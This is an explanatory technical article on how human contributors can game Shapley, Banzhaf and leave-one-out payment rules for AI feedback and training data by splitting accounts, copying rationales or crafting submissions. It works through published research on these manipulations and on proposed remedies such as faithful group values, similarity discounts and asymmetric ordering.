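$$G = \frac{k\,w_{k+1}}{w_2}.$$

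The weight $w_m$ is 1 for the leave-one-out score, $1/m$ for the Shapley value and $1/2^{\,m-1}$ for the raw Banzhaf value. The table shows the resulting gains.

| A's accounts | Raw leave-one-out | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Leave-one-out pay is the easiest to exploit, because each account can earn the whole 600 dollars. Under the raw Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from a second account and loses money with a third.

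However, B still loses pay when A opens a second account. B's raw Banzhaf pay drops from 300 to 150 dollars while A's total stays at 300, so A could harm a rival this way without losing any pay. The firm now pays out only 450 of the 600 dollars. If it normalizes the scores to distribute the rest, each account gets 200 dollars and A again collects 400, which restores the incentive to split.

### A cost for each account

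The formulas so far assume that accounts are free. Burnat and Davidson also consider a fixed cost for each extra account. When all $n$ contributors are essential, going from $k$ accounts to $k+1$ raises the splitter's share of the Shapley payments by

$$\frac{n-1}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}.$$

This amount shrinks as $k$ grows, so any fixed cost per account eventually makes another account unprofitable. In the example, A's second account adds 100 dollars, the third 50, the fourth 30 and the fifth 20. If each extra account costs 25 dollars, A stops at four, collects 480 dollars and keeps 405 after costs, well above the 300 dollars A would earn by honestly using one account.

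With $n$ contributors, an account must cost at least $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of an honest contributor's pay to deter people from opening even a second one. That is a third with two contributors and 82% with ten. A firm could hardly charge such a fee, because honest people would have to pay it on their only account. Identity checks are more promising because they are a small burden for honest people but a large one for someone who needs a false identity.

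### Splitting in weighted voting games

Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in weighted voting games since the 1970s, under the name "paradox of size". In these games, each party has a weight, and a group of parties wins if its combined weight reaches a quota. A winning group has a value of 1 and a losing group has a value of 0. The Shapley value then measures each party's power, and a party can change its power by splitting in two.

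Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) showed in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that splitting can help the person who does it, hurt them or make no difference. Their examples also apply to a judge that corrects an error once it has seen enough evidence. Suppose three reviewers each supply two different pieces of evidence, and one of them submits the two pieces from separate accounts. The effect on that reviewer's pay depends on how many of the six pieces the judge needs.

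| Pieces needed | Share when honest | Share after splitting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

When the judge needs all six pieces, every account is essential and splitting raises the splitter's pay, as in the slogan example. When the judge needs only five, the other two reviewers supply four and either of the splitter's accounts can supply the fifth. The two accounts are then substitutes for each other, so splitting halves the splitter's pay.

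Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting in two multiplies a player's Shapley pay by between $2/(n+1)$ and $2n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of players. With three players these limits are 0.5 and 1.5, so the table contains both extremes. For the normalized Banzhaf value, the factor lies between $1/n$ and 2.

Their method of counting orders of arrival also gives an upper limit for rationales, provided that extra rationales never make the result worse. Put the other $n-1$ contributors in a random order. There are $n$ gaps where A could arrive, counting the two ends, and A's Shapley value is the average of what A would add in each gap. If A uses $k$ accounts, they scatter among the gaps. The accounts that land in one gap cannot add more between them than A's whole contribution would add there. The chance that at least one account lands in a given gap is $k/(n+k-1)$. (For the first gap, this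 is simply the chance that one of A's accounts comes first.) An honest A lands in each gap with probability $1/n$. The gain is therefore at most

$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

This equals the gain in the unanimity game, so the worst case for the firm is a group in which everyone is essential. The limit doesn't hold if extra feedback can lower the value, as harmful training data sometimes does.

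Using more accounts can also backfire. Suppose two reviewers have five pieces of evidence each and the judge needs six. If one reviewer splits their evidence between two accounts, their total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If they use five accounts with one piece each, it falls to 1/6, because the other reviewer completes the evidence in every order except those in which that other reviewer arrives first.

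### Merging and the Banzhaf value

The raw Banzhaf value has an unusual property: if two players merge, the merged player earns exactly what the two earned separately. Equally, splitting in two never changes a contributor's total. Rey and Rothe (2018), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, state this for voting games, but it holds for any value function. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two accounts and $S$ any set of the other contributors. Half of the sets that $a$ can join contain $b$ and half do not, so on average over $S$ the two accounts earn

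$$\begin{aligned}
Bz_a &: \tfrac12\big[v(S\cup a)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(S\cup ab)-v(S\cup b)\big],\\
Bz_b &: \tfrac12\big[v(S\cup b)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(S\cup ab)-v(S\cup a)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

When these are added, the terms with only one of the accounts cancel, leaving $v(S\cup ab)-v(S)$, which is what the unsplit contributor would add to $S$.

Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, found the same result by counting the sets in which a player turns a loss into a win. Splitting in two exactly doubles the player's combined count, but the number of possible sets also doubles, so the raw value stays the same. The normalized value can change, because it is divided by the total of everyone's counts, and the other players' counts need not double. In the slogan example, A's count goes from 1 to 2 while B's stays at 1, so A's normalized share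 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Splitting can raise a player's total share under the normalized Banzhaf value while lowering it under the Shapley value. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one player of weight 2, four players of weight 1 and a quota of 5. If the large player splits into two players of weight 1, all six are equal and the splitter's combined share becomes 1/3 under both rules. That is down from 2/5 under the Shapley value and up from 5/17 under the normalized Banzhaf value.

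The raw Banzhaf value also stops being neutral when a contributor uses more than two accounts. Splitting one of two accounts again leaves the combined pay of its halves unchanged, but it can change what the contributor's other account earns. The contributor loses from this in the unanimity game but can gain with a different rationale. Suppose a reviewer offers three arguments, any two of which would convince the judge to correct an error worth 600 dollars, and nobody else's work affects the outcome. With a single account, the reviewer earns 600 dollars. With one account per argument, each argument is decisive when exactly one of the other two is present, which happens in half the subsets. Each account therefore earns 300 dollars, and the firm owes 900 for an improvement worth 600. The Shapley value would pay 200 per account, or 600 in total.

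The raw Banzhaf value can also reward merging. If four reviewers are all essential to the 600 dollars, each earns 75 dollars. Three of them together earn 225, but they would earn 300 if they submitted their work as one person.

### Finding a split that pays

Splitting can backfire, so a manipulator has to find a profitable split, which is hard in theory. Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists in a weighted voting game is NP-hard for both the Shapley value and the normalized Banzhaf value, even when the player can only split into two equal parts. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Rey and Rothe strengthened this result for splits into a fixed number of accounts by showing that the problem is complete for PP, a class that researchers believe is far larger than NP. Their result holds for two or more accounts under the Shapley value and three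 or more under the raw Banzhaf value.

These results give a firm very little protection, because they concern the hardest cases, which rely on players with enormous weights. When weights are moderate and the number of accounts is small, a manipulator can try every split, and Aziz and Paterson give an algorithm that finds the best one this way.

Aziz and colleagues tested this brute-force approach on random voting games with 5 to 24 players. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and chose the quota at random. For a given player, they tried every way of splitting the weight into two whole numbers and estimated the resulting power by sampling. They found a profitable split in more than 95.5% of games under the Shapley value and more than 92.5% under the normalized Banzhaf value.

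But fewer than 40% of the splits tested under the Shapley value were profitable, so someone who split at random would usually lose. Finding a profitable split also requires knowing every player's weight and the quota. These are public in a parliament, but someone who writes rationales rarely sees other people's submissions or the firm's test cases. This lack of information probably protects a firm better than computational hardness does. It protects less against people who submit work every week, because they can try different splits and compare their payments. It also doesn't help when a contributor can tell that everyone's work is essential, because any split into parts that are all essential is then profitable.

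### Shell companies

The slogan example depended on complements. Large batches of similar feedback are usually substitutes, but splitting a batch between accounts can still raise the supplier's total pay. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. It works against a common shortcut in data valuation, which treats each supplier's whole dataset as one player when calculating Shapley values.

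Suppose contractors A and B each supply 100 similar rationales. The first 50 rationales improve a judge's accuracy by 8 points, the next 50 by 4, the next 50 by 2 and the last 50 by 1, whoever wrote them. All 200 add 15 points, and each contractor gets credit for 7.5. Now B registers two companies with 50 rationales each. A's rationales add 12 points if they are counted first, 6 if second and 3 if third. The average of these, 7, is A's new share, so B's two companies get 8 between them.

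B gains because a large batch earns little when it arrives late, and two small batches spread that risk. If one of B's companies arrives early, it collects the high early returns even when the other arrives last. A can split too, which brings both contractors back to 7.5 but leaves the firm managing four accounts instead of two.

Diminishing returns alone are not enough for this to work. Lee and colleagues assume that all the items come from the same source, so that the expected value $\bar U(s)$ depends only on the number of items $s$. Let $r(s)=\bar U(s+1)-\bar U(s)$ be the return on one more item. The researchers prove that splitting raises a group's expected pay if

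$$r(s)-r(s+1) \;>\; r(s+1)-r(s+2) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Economists call this condition prudence. When returns are diminishing, prudence means that the drop from one item's return to the next keeps getting smaller. If 50 rationales count as one item, the returns in the example are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the drops are 4, 2 and 1. If the returns were 8, 6, 4 and 2, every drop would be 2 and splitting would change nothing. Learning curves often flatten gradually, which makes the condition plausible for training data and perhaps for large sets of rationales.

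The formula behind their proof works for other value functions too, and it explains all the Shapley examples of splitting in two. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two halves. Their overlap when the set $S$ is already present is

$$O(S)=v(S\cup a)+v(S\cup b)-v(S)-v(S\cup ab),$$

which is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. If there are $K$ other contributors and $\bar O_m$ is the average overlap when $m$ of them are present, splitting changes pay by

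$$\frac{1}{(K+1)(K+2)}\sum_{m=0}^{K}(K-2m)\,\bar O_m .$$

The factor $K-2m$ is positive when few of the others are present and negative when most are. Splitting therefore tends to raise a person's total pay when the two halves overlap more in a small group than in a large one. In the contractor example, B's halves overlap by 4 points when A is absent and by 1 when A is present, so B gains $(4-1)/6 = 0.5$ points. In the slogan example, the overlap of A's halves, as a share of the total, is 0 without B and −1 with B, so A's share rises by $(0+1)/6 = 1/6$, from 1/2 to 2/3.

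Lee and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a simple classification task. Two groups each supplied 100 points from the same distribution, and the value of a dataset was the test accuracy of a classifier trained on it. They left the first group whole and split the second into two, three and four parts. The first group's value fell, although the data had not changed. They present this as an illustration without error bars, but report the same trend in repeated runs.

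The researchers also tried the attack on royalties for an image generator trained on 30 logos from each of four brands. After they split Google's logos into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, both brands' royalty shares rose. Both received more than Vodafone for images the model produced when asked for a Vodafone logo.

### Paying for items instead of accounts

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every item and pay each group the sum for its items, which they call the Faithful Group Shapley Value. Moving an item from one account to another doesn't change any item's value, so the owner's total stays the same. In the contractor example, each set of 50 rationales is worth 3.75 points, and B gets 7.5 points whether the two sets are in one company or two.

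They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Four are versions of the usual Shapley axioms, adapted to groups. The fifth, faithfulness, requires that a group's value not depend on how the remaining items are grouped. The proof has three steps:

1. Put every item in its own group. The four usual axioms then give each item its ordinary Shapley value.
2. Combine some items into a group $S$ and leave the rest on their own. By faithfulness, each item outside $S$ keeps its Shapley value. Budget balance gives everything else to $S$, and this remainder is the sum of the Shapley values of the items in $S$.
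3. Regroup the items outside $S$ in any way. By faithfulness, the value of $S$ does not change.

This rule doesn't contradict Burnat and Davidson's theorem, because its players are items instead of accounts. But it works only if the list of items is fixed, which Lee and colleagues assume. They leave open how to stop people from copying valuable items without losing this protection.

The rule also takes more computation. The paper's approximation method needs at least roughly one evaluation of $v$ for every item in the pool. This is manageable for a judge that uses 50 rationales in its prompt, but a reward model trained on 40,000 rationales would need tens of thousands of training runs unless the firm had a shortcut.

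### What counts as one rationale

None of these papers tests its results on written rationales, where defining the list of items is a serious problem because a writer can put the same five points in one long rationale or five short ones. A photograph of a logo, by contrast, is one item no matter who submits it.

If the firm treats each submitted text as an item and sums pay over items, people no longer gain by opening extra accounts, but they can gain the same amount by splitting their work into more texts. Suppose A's instructions on the slogan consist of five steps, all of them essential, and B's remark about hashtags is also essential. A earns 1/2 of the total by submitting the instructions as one text, but 5/6 by submitting each step separately from the same account.

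The firm could choose the items itself, for example by having a language model break every rationale into separate claims, so that it would no longer matter how a writer divides the text between submissions. But writers could still phrase one idea as several claims, and the firm would have to decide whether "count the characters" and "reject anything over 100" are two reasons or two halves of one. The rule would also favour long chains of small steps over single insights. If A's five steps counted separately, B's remark would earn 1/6 of the total, even though the judge needs it as much as all of A's steps together.

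Burnat and Davidson treat the size of the unit as a choice for the payment system's designer. For feedback, the safest choice is probably a unit that the firm controls, such as one reviewer's complete answer to one assigned comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* already collected explanations in this form. Five sentences from one reviewer still count as one unit. Reviewers can add units only by judging more comparisons, which is real work, or by getting several accounts assigned to the same comparison.

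Random assignment makes the second route difficult in a large pool. If the firm picks five accounts for each comparison from a pool of 6,400 people, one of whom has two accounts, the chance that it picks both of that person's accounts is about one in two million. If it picks three from a pool of ten specialists, one of whom has two accounts, the chance is about one in 18. Random assignment therefore gives a firm less protection in small pools of specialists, where splitting also pays most because rationales are most likely to be complements.

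## Copying one's own or another person's rationale

A reviewer with two accounts can submit the same rationale from both, or use the second account to submit one that another reviewer wrote. Either takes less effort than finding a profitable way to split a rationale between the accounts.

In the earlier example, the rationales of reviewers A and B raise a judge's accuracy by 6 and 4 points separately and by 8 together. If each reviewer has one account, A has a Shapley value of 5 and B has 3.

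### Two kinds of copy

Suppose B submits an exact copy of B's rationale from a second account. The copy gives the judge no new information, so the judge's accuracy still rises by 8 points, but there are now three submissions and six possible orders of arrival. Each of B's two submissions arrives first in two of the orders and adds 4 points each time. In one order it arrives second, just after A's, and adds 2. In the other three, B's other submission has already arrived, so it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is (4 + 4 + 2)/6 = 1.67, and B's total is 3.33. The extra third of a point comes from A, whose pay falls to 4.67.

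Under the raw Banzhaf value, each of B's two identical submissions can join four subsets of the other two submissions. It adds 4 to the empty set, 2 to A's rationale alone, and nothing to the two subsets that contain the other copy. Each copy earns 6/4 = 1.5, so B's total stays at 3. If B submits three copies, each earns 6/8 = 0.75 and the total drops to 2.25.

Normalizing the scores restores the incentive to copy. When B submits one copy, A's raw Banzhaf value falls from 5 to 4.5, so the scores add up to only 7.5. Scaling them so that they total 8 gives B 3.2 points. Under leave-one-out scoring, B's total falls from 2 to 0, because removing either of B's submissions leaves the other in place.

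Suppose B keeps the original rationale and uses the second account to submit a copy of A's. A's text and the copy each add 6 when they come first (two of the six orders), 4 when they come second after B's (one order), and nothing otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 16/6 = 2.67. B's own rationale adds 4 in the two orders where it comes first and 2 in the other four, so its value is also 2.67. B therefore receives 5.33 in total and A receives 2.67. Under the raw Banzhaf value, all three submissions earn 10/4 = 2.5, so B's total is 5. Leave-one-out scoring leaves B's pay at 8 − 6 = 2 but cuts A's from 4 to 0, because the firm could now remove A's text without losing accuracy.

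| Rule | B, honest | B, after copying B's own | B, after copying A's | A, before and after B copies A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 5 → 2.67 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 → 2.5 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 3 | 3.2 | 5.33 | 5 → 2.67 |
| Raw leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 → 0 |
| Normalized leave-one-out | 2.67 | 0 | 8 | 5.33 → 0 |

A payment rule has replication robustness if contributors cannot raise their total pay by submitting copies of their own work. In the example, the raw Banzhaf value and the raw leave-one-out score both meet this condition, but the condition doesn't cover theft or spite. Under the raw Banzhaf value, B gains two thirds by stealing from A. Under raw leave-one-out pay, B can reduce A's earnings to zero at no cost, and if the firm then normalizes the scores, B receives all of the pay.

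Theft is hard to prevent because a copy adds exactly as much as the original to any set of other people's work, so a symmetric rule has to pay the two the same. The firm must then either pay the thief or pay the author nothing. To pay only the author, it needs information that the value function doesn't contain, such as who wrote the text first.

### Which rules reward self-copying

Han and colleagues worked out which semivalues have replication robustness. They assume diminishing returns, and they assume that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original or another copy. Let $z_i(c)$ be contributor $i$'s average marginal contribution to sets of $c$ other people's submissions. Under diminishing returns, this average never rises as $c$ grows. If there are $n$ contributors and $i$ submits $r$ extra copies, $i$'s total pay is

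$$\sum_{c=0}^{n-1} \alpha_c^{r}\, z_i(c), \qquad \alpha_c^{r} = (r+1)\binom{n-1}{c}\, w_c^{(n+r)},$$

where $w_c^{(m)}$ is the weight the rule gives to each set of size $c$ when there are $m$ submissions. Copying doesn't change the $z_i(c)$, because they come from the original game. It only changes the weights on them.

In the two-reviewer example, $z_B(0) = 4$ and $z_B(1) = 2$. The table gives B's weights on these two numbers.

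| Rule | No copies | One extra copy | Two extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Shapley weights always add up to 1, but each copy moves some weight from the 2 to the 4, because with more copies B is more likely to have one that arrives before A's rationale. The first copy doesn't change the Banzhaf weights, since splitting in two never changes a contributor's raw Banzhaf total, but further copies shrink them.

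The main theorem turns this pattern into a test. A semivalue has replication robustness in every game that meets the two assumptions if and only if, for every number of copies $r$ and every size $p$,

$$\sum_{c=0}^{p} \alpha_c^{r} \;\leq\; \sum_{c=0}^{p} \alpha_c^{0}.$$

In words, copying must not increase the total weight on sets of size $p$ or smaller, for any $p$. This condition is sufficient because the copier's pay equals the sum over $p$ of the drop $z_i(p) - z_i(p+1)$ times the total weight up to $p$, counting $z_i(n)$ as zero. None of the drops is negative, so if copying raises none of these totals, it can't raise pay. The condition is also necessary. If copying raises the total weight up to some $p$, it raises pay in a task where the first $p+1$ different rationales add one point each and later ones add nothing, because the copier's pay in that task equals that total.

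The Shapley value fails the test. Han and colleagues prove that a copier's total Shapley value never falls as the number of copies grows, that each new copy adds no more than the last, and that the total approaches $v(\{i\})$, the value of the contributor's work on its own. As B adds copies, B's total rises from 3 to 3.33, 3.5 and 3.6, and approaches 4. Under the raw Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score, B's total approaches zero.

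B can therefore gain at most a third, but the incentive to copy is much stronger when everyone has submitted the same thing. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) studies a market in which, for example, shops sell records of customer traffic to logistics companies that want to forecast demand. Its bound on the value of each copy implies that someone with $k$ identical submissions among $n$ contributors can multiply their Shapley pay by at most $nk/(n+k-1)$. Splitting has the same limit, but reaches it when everyone's work is essential, whereas copying reaches it when everyone's work is identical.

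Copying matters for feedback because firms often ask several people to judge the same comparison. Suppose five reviewers independently give the same reason, and that reason is worth 10 points in total. Under the Shapley value, each earns 2. If one of them submits it twice, that reviewer holds two of the six texts and earns 3.33. A reviewer who submits it from five accounts holds five of nine and earns 5.56.

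When rationales are complements, copying one's own lowers one's pay. In the example of the slogan that exceeded the character limit, A's and B's remarks were worth 600 dollars together and nothing apart. If A submits a copy of A's own remark, A's total falls from 300 to 200 dollars and B's rises to 400, because A's two texts can replace each other while B's remains essential. Copying another person's rationale still raises one's pay, so a firm can't rely on complementarity to protect its reviewers from copying. If B copies A's remark instead, B earns 400 dollars for B's own remark and 100 for the copy.

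### Reworded copies and a modified Shapley value

Han and colleagues also consider a copier who rewords the text to hide the copying. Suppose each reworded version adds as much as the original to other people's work, but at most $\varepsilon$ to a set that already contains another version. Rewording then raises the copier's total by at most $(r+1)\varepsilon$ compared with exact copies. If B submits three versions and each adds at most 0.1 points to the others, B gains at most 0.3 points from the rewording. A rule that resists exact copies therefore nearly resists paraphrases too, and the firm doesn't have to detect them.

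The paper also proposes a "Robust Shapley value", which keeps the Shapley weights for large sets but reduces the weight of each small set to that of a middle-sized one. With only two submissions, both rules give the same payments, so an honest B earns 3. If B submits a copy of B's own rationale, B's total falls to 2. The payments are then no longer budget-balanced, because the firm pays out only 5.67 of the 8 points. If B copies A's rationale instead, B earns 3.67 and A's pay falls from 5 to 1.67, so B still gains by copying A.

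### Copying in a simulated data market

Han and colleagues tested their results on three standard machine-learning tasks: predicting forest type from terrain features, and two kinds of image classification. In each test, three to five honest sellers and one copier each held either 1,000 or more examples or a share of the image classes. The researchers measured the value of a group of sellers by the accuracy of a neural network trained on their pooled data. They then let the copier enter the same data again under new names.

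Both assumptions held approximately. A seller's average marginal contribution fell as the group grew, and a copy added almost nothing once the group was so large that it had to contain another copy. In every test, the copier's share of Shapley pay rose with the number of copies. The researchers report that the Banzhaf value and the Robust Shapley value resisted the attack. Leave-one-out scores varied with the randomness of training, because each depends on a single comparison between two trained models.

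The plots show the copier's percentage of all pay, and its trend can differ from the trend in the actual amounts, although the paper says the two match. For example, when B submits one copy, B's raw Banzhaf total stays at 3 but B's share rises from 37.5% to 40%. A firm that divides a fixed sum pays by share, so it should check the normalized rule it uses.

It is also unclear how well the second assumption fits rationales. An AI judge may give an instruction more weight if it appears twice, and a reward model certainly can give more weight to comparisons that are duplicated in its training data. If the repetition improves the test score, the copier earns money even under the raw Banzhaf value, because the combined payment for the two copies is based on what they add as a pair.

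### Discounting similar submissions

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't combine budget balance with replication robustness. Their proof resembles the one for splitting. If A and B sell identical data, A can raise its share from half to two thirds by entering a copy. The market has to pay for the copy because it is indistinguishable from an honest third seller's data.

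Their own remedy keeps symmetry and gives up budget balance. It multiplies each Shapley value by a penalty for resembling other submissions:

$$\text{pay}_i = Sh_i \cdot \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)\Big).$$

$s(i,j)$ measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For numerical data, the measure could be the cosine of the angle between two data vectors. For rationales, a firm would need a measure that scores two texts as similar when they give the same reason in different words.

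Under the paper's condition for choosing the penalty, the penalty factor $f$ must satisfy $(c+1)f(x+c) \leq f(x)$, where $x$ is a submission's total similarity to the others and $c$ is the number of copies its owner adds. For the exponential penalty, this means $(c+1)e^{-\lambda c} \leq 1$. A single copy is the hardest case and requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. At that strength, each exact duplicate in the pool halves a submission's pay.

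If the measure treats A's and B's original rationales as completely different, B's total falls from 3 to 1.67 when B submits a copy of B's own. If B copies A's instead, B earns 2.67 for B's own rationale and 1.33 for the copy, for a total of 4, while A's pay falls from 5 to 1.33. The discount applies equally to A's rationale and B's copy of it, so it reduces what B gains from the copying but increases what A loses.

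It also penalizes honest people who agree. With $\lambda = \ln 2$, two reviewers who independently give the same reason, worth 10 points, receive 2.5 points each instead of 5. If $m$ reviewers agree, the firm pays out only $1/2^{m-1}$ of the reason's value in total.

| Reviewers who independently agree | Shapley pay for each | Discounted pay for each | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
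| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agarwal and colleagues regard the discount as an incentive to supply data that differs from what others are selling. That makes sense for a company deciding which records to collect, but less sense for feedback, where agreement between independent reviewers is evidence that they are right. Reviewers who expect their colleagues to notice an obvious flaw would have reason to write about something less important.

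### Charging every account for what it receives

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, object that the similarity discount takes money from honest parties, and they change the value function instead. Their market is for organizations that all want the model they are helping to train, such as hospitals that pool patient records to detect cancer. Every account both sells data and buys the finished model, so an extra account created to submit copied data must also pay for the model.

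Let $q(S)$ be the quality of a model trained on the data of the accounts in $S$. The new value function counts the quality of the shared model plus what each member gains over training alone:

$$v(S) = q(S) + \sum_{j \in S} \big[q(S) - q(\{j\})\big].$$

Each account pays for its own gain, $a_i = q(N) - q(\{i\})$. The market pools these payments and divides them in proportion to the accounts' Shapley values under the new $v$. In practice, each account deposits enough at the start to pay for a perfect model and gets the unused part back.

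Suppose A and B are now two firms that both want the judge, and $q$ still has the values 6, 4 and 8. A gains 2 points of accuracy from joining and B gains 4. Each pays its gain into the pot, which then holds 6. The new value function is 6 for A alone, 4 for B alone, and 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 for the pair, so the Shapley values are 8 for A and 6 for B. B pays in 4 and receives 6/14 of the pot, or 2.57, so it pays A a net 1.43 for a judge that is 4 points better than its own.

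If B enters a copy, B pays in 8 across two accounts, and the pot grows to 10. B gets back 8/18 of the pot, or 4.44. B's net cost rises from 1.43 to 3.56, so copying leaves B worse off.

Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that self-copying never pays in this market if copies leave the model unchanged, extra data never makes it worse, and data becomes more valuable as the pool grows. The third assumption is the opposite of the diminishing returns in Han and colleagues' theorem, and is doubtful for large pools of similar feedback. They note that it is sufficient but not necessary. The example supports this, since $q$ has diminishing returns and copying still costs B money.

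The researchers tested the market on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment, ten parties each supplied 1,000 images of a different digit, and one party entered up to 50 copies of its data. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, although copying the images of 4 made the model a little worse at recognizing 0. In another experiment, one party held images of 0 and 8, and a second held images of 2 and 8. When the value function was plain accuracy, the second party's combined Shapley value rose as it added copies, and the first party's fell. Under the new function, the two parties' values stayed equal.

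The fee doesn't prevent theft. If B opens a second account with a copy of A's data, that account pays in only 2, because A's data is good enough to need little improvement. By the same formulas, B's net cost across both accounts and A's net income both fall from 1.43 to 0.17. The paper's main protection against theft is separate from its payment rule. The platform keeps everyone's data encrypted and gives participants only a trained model.

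The scheme suits firms that share a judge, but would be hard to apply to individual reviewers. A freelancer who writes rationales wouldn't pay for a more accurate judge because they have no use for one.

### Paying originals before copies

The remaining option is to give up symmetry. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, start from a broker who duplicates an entire training set and adds the copies to the pool. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the broker takes half of the total value without contributing anything. Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts submissions into groups $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ and averages only over orders in which every earlier group arrives before every later one. For a submission $i$ in group $D_t$, with $U_{t-1}$ standing for everything in the earlier groups, the value is

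$$\frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{S \subseteq D_t \setminus \{i\}} \binom{|D_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1} MC_i(U_{t-1} \cup S).$$

This is the Shapley value within the group, measured relative to what the firm already had. Each group's total pay equals the improvement it brings, $v(U_t) - v(U_{t-1})$, so budget balance holds.

If A's and B's original rationales form the first group and B's copy comes later, A earns 5, B earns 3 and the copy earns nothing, whichever rationale B copied. The firm doesn't need a similarity measure, because the first group already contains the copy's content. A paraphrase earns only what it adds, which could be a fair reward if the new wording makes the point clearer to the judge.

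The table compares this rule with the other repairs. The row for the redesigned value function shows net payments in a market where B also buys the judge, so only the changes across that row, not the amounts themselves, can be compared with the other rows.

| Repair | B, honest | B, after copying B's own | B, after copying A's | A, before and after B copies A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 3.67 | 5 → 1.67 |
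| Similarity discount, $\lambda = \ln 2$ | 3 | 1.67 | 4 | 5 → 1.33 |
| Redesigned value function | −1.43 | −3.56 | −0.17 | 1.43 → 0.17 |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley, copy in a later group | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 → 5 |

Zheng and colleagues simulated the broker's attack with handwritten digits and a classifier that labels each image by a vote among the five most similar training images. As the broker added one and then two copies of every image, the original contributors' share of ordinary Shapley pay shrank, but their total under the asymmetric rule stayed almost the same. The broker still earned a small amount under that rule because duplicates can change the outcome of a vote. In a second test, the broker added slightly rotated or shifted versions of the images and kept the ones with positive value. The contributors again kept their full pay, and the broker was paid only for the additional improvement.

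One of the paper's axioms, which replaces symmetry, needs correcting. It assigns zero to the earlier of two submissions in different groups if both would add the same amount to any set of the others. Taken literally, this gives the original zero, while the paper's formula gives the copy zero. The axiom fits the formula if it covers only pairs that add nothing unless both are present. The corrected axiom shows another problem with paying by time. If A's remark about the slogan arrives in an earlier group than B's, A earns nothing and B earns all 600 dollars, so people whose work complements other people's have a reason to wait.

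People whose work overlaps with others' have a reason to submit early. If every submission is its own group, A earns 6 and B earns 2 when A submits first, but they earn 4 each when B does. A reviewer who independently finds the same flaw an hour after a colleague earns nothing for it. This is harsher than the similarity discount, under which both earn something.

The scheme depends on the correct order. Zheng and colleagues take the order as given and leave the effect of mistakes in it to future work. The order is fairly clear in their main applications, because a broker's altered images must come after the originals and training rounds happen in a known sequence. With rationales, the firm may know only when each text reached its server. If B sees A's draft and submits a copy first, the copy and B's own rationale form the earlier group and earn 5 and 3 points. B gets all 8 points and A gets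 none, which is less than A would get under the ordinary Shapley value.

A firm could reduce this risk by collecting rationales in sealed batches. Reviewers couldn't read each other's work before the deadline, so they could only copy it in a later batch, where a copy earns nothing. Reviewers who independently agree within a batch would share the credit, and none would gain by submitting earlier than the others. But the Shapley value would still determine pay within a batch, so B could submit the same rationale from two accounts before the deadline and collect 3.33 points instead of 3.

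## Submissions crafted to raise their own measured contribution

Sealed batches stop reviewers from copying one another, but a reviewer can still write something new just to score well. Researchers have published two detailed attacks of this kind. In one, a contributor alters a submission to get more credit from the scoring method. In the other, a contributor supplies honest data but cheats in the comparisons that determine its pay. Both teams worked with training data, mostly images and tables, so applying their results to rationales is an extrapolation.

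### Paying for the most influential examples

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, study a developer who buys training data in repeated rounds. The developer uses data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example affected a model's outputs. For each example $v$ in a validation set $V$, the developer ranks all the training examples by how much they helped the model on $v$, and pays a fixed amount for each of the top $k$. It pays nothing for lower ranks because estimates of small contributions are unreliable. Contributor $a$'s share of the pay is

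$$c_a = \frac{1}{k\,|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(\text{number of } a\text{'s examples in the top } k \text{ for } v\big).$$

The team set $k$ at 100. In a typical test, the attacker supplied 100 of about 11,000 training examples and received about 1% of the pay when behaving honestly.

The attacker can't see the other training data, the validation set, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. But most of the training data stays the same from one round to the next, so what the attacker learns about the old model also applies to the new one. The attacker can make only small changes to real examples, because a developer would notice crude fakes.

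### Why unusual examples earn credit

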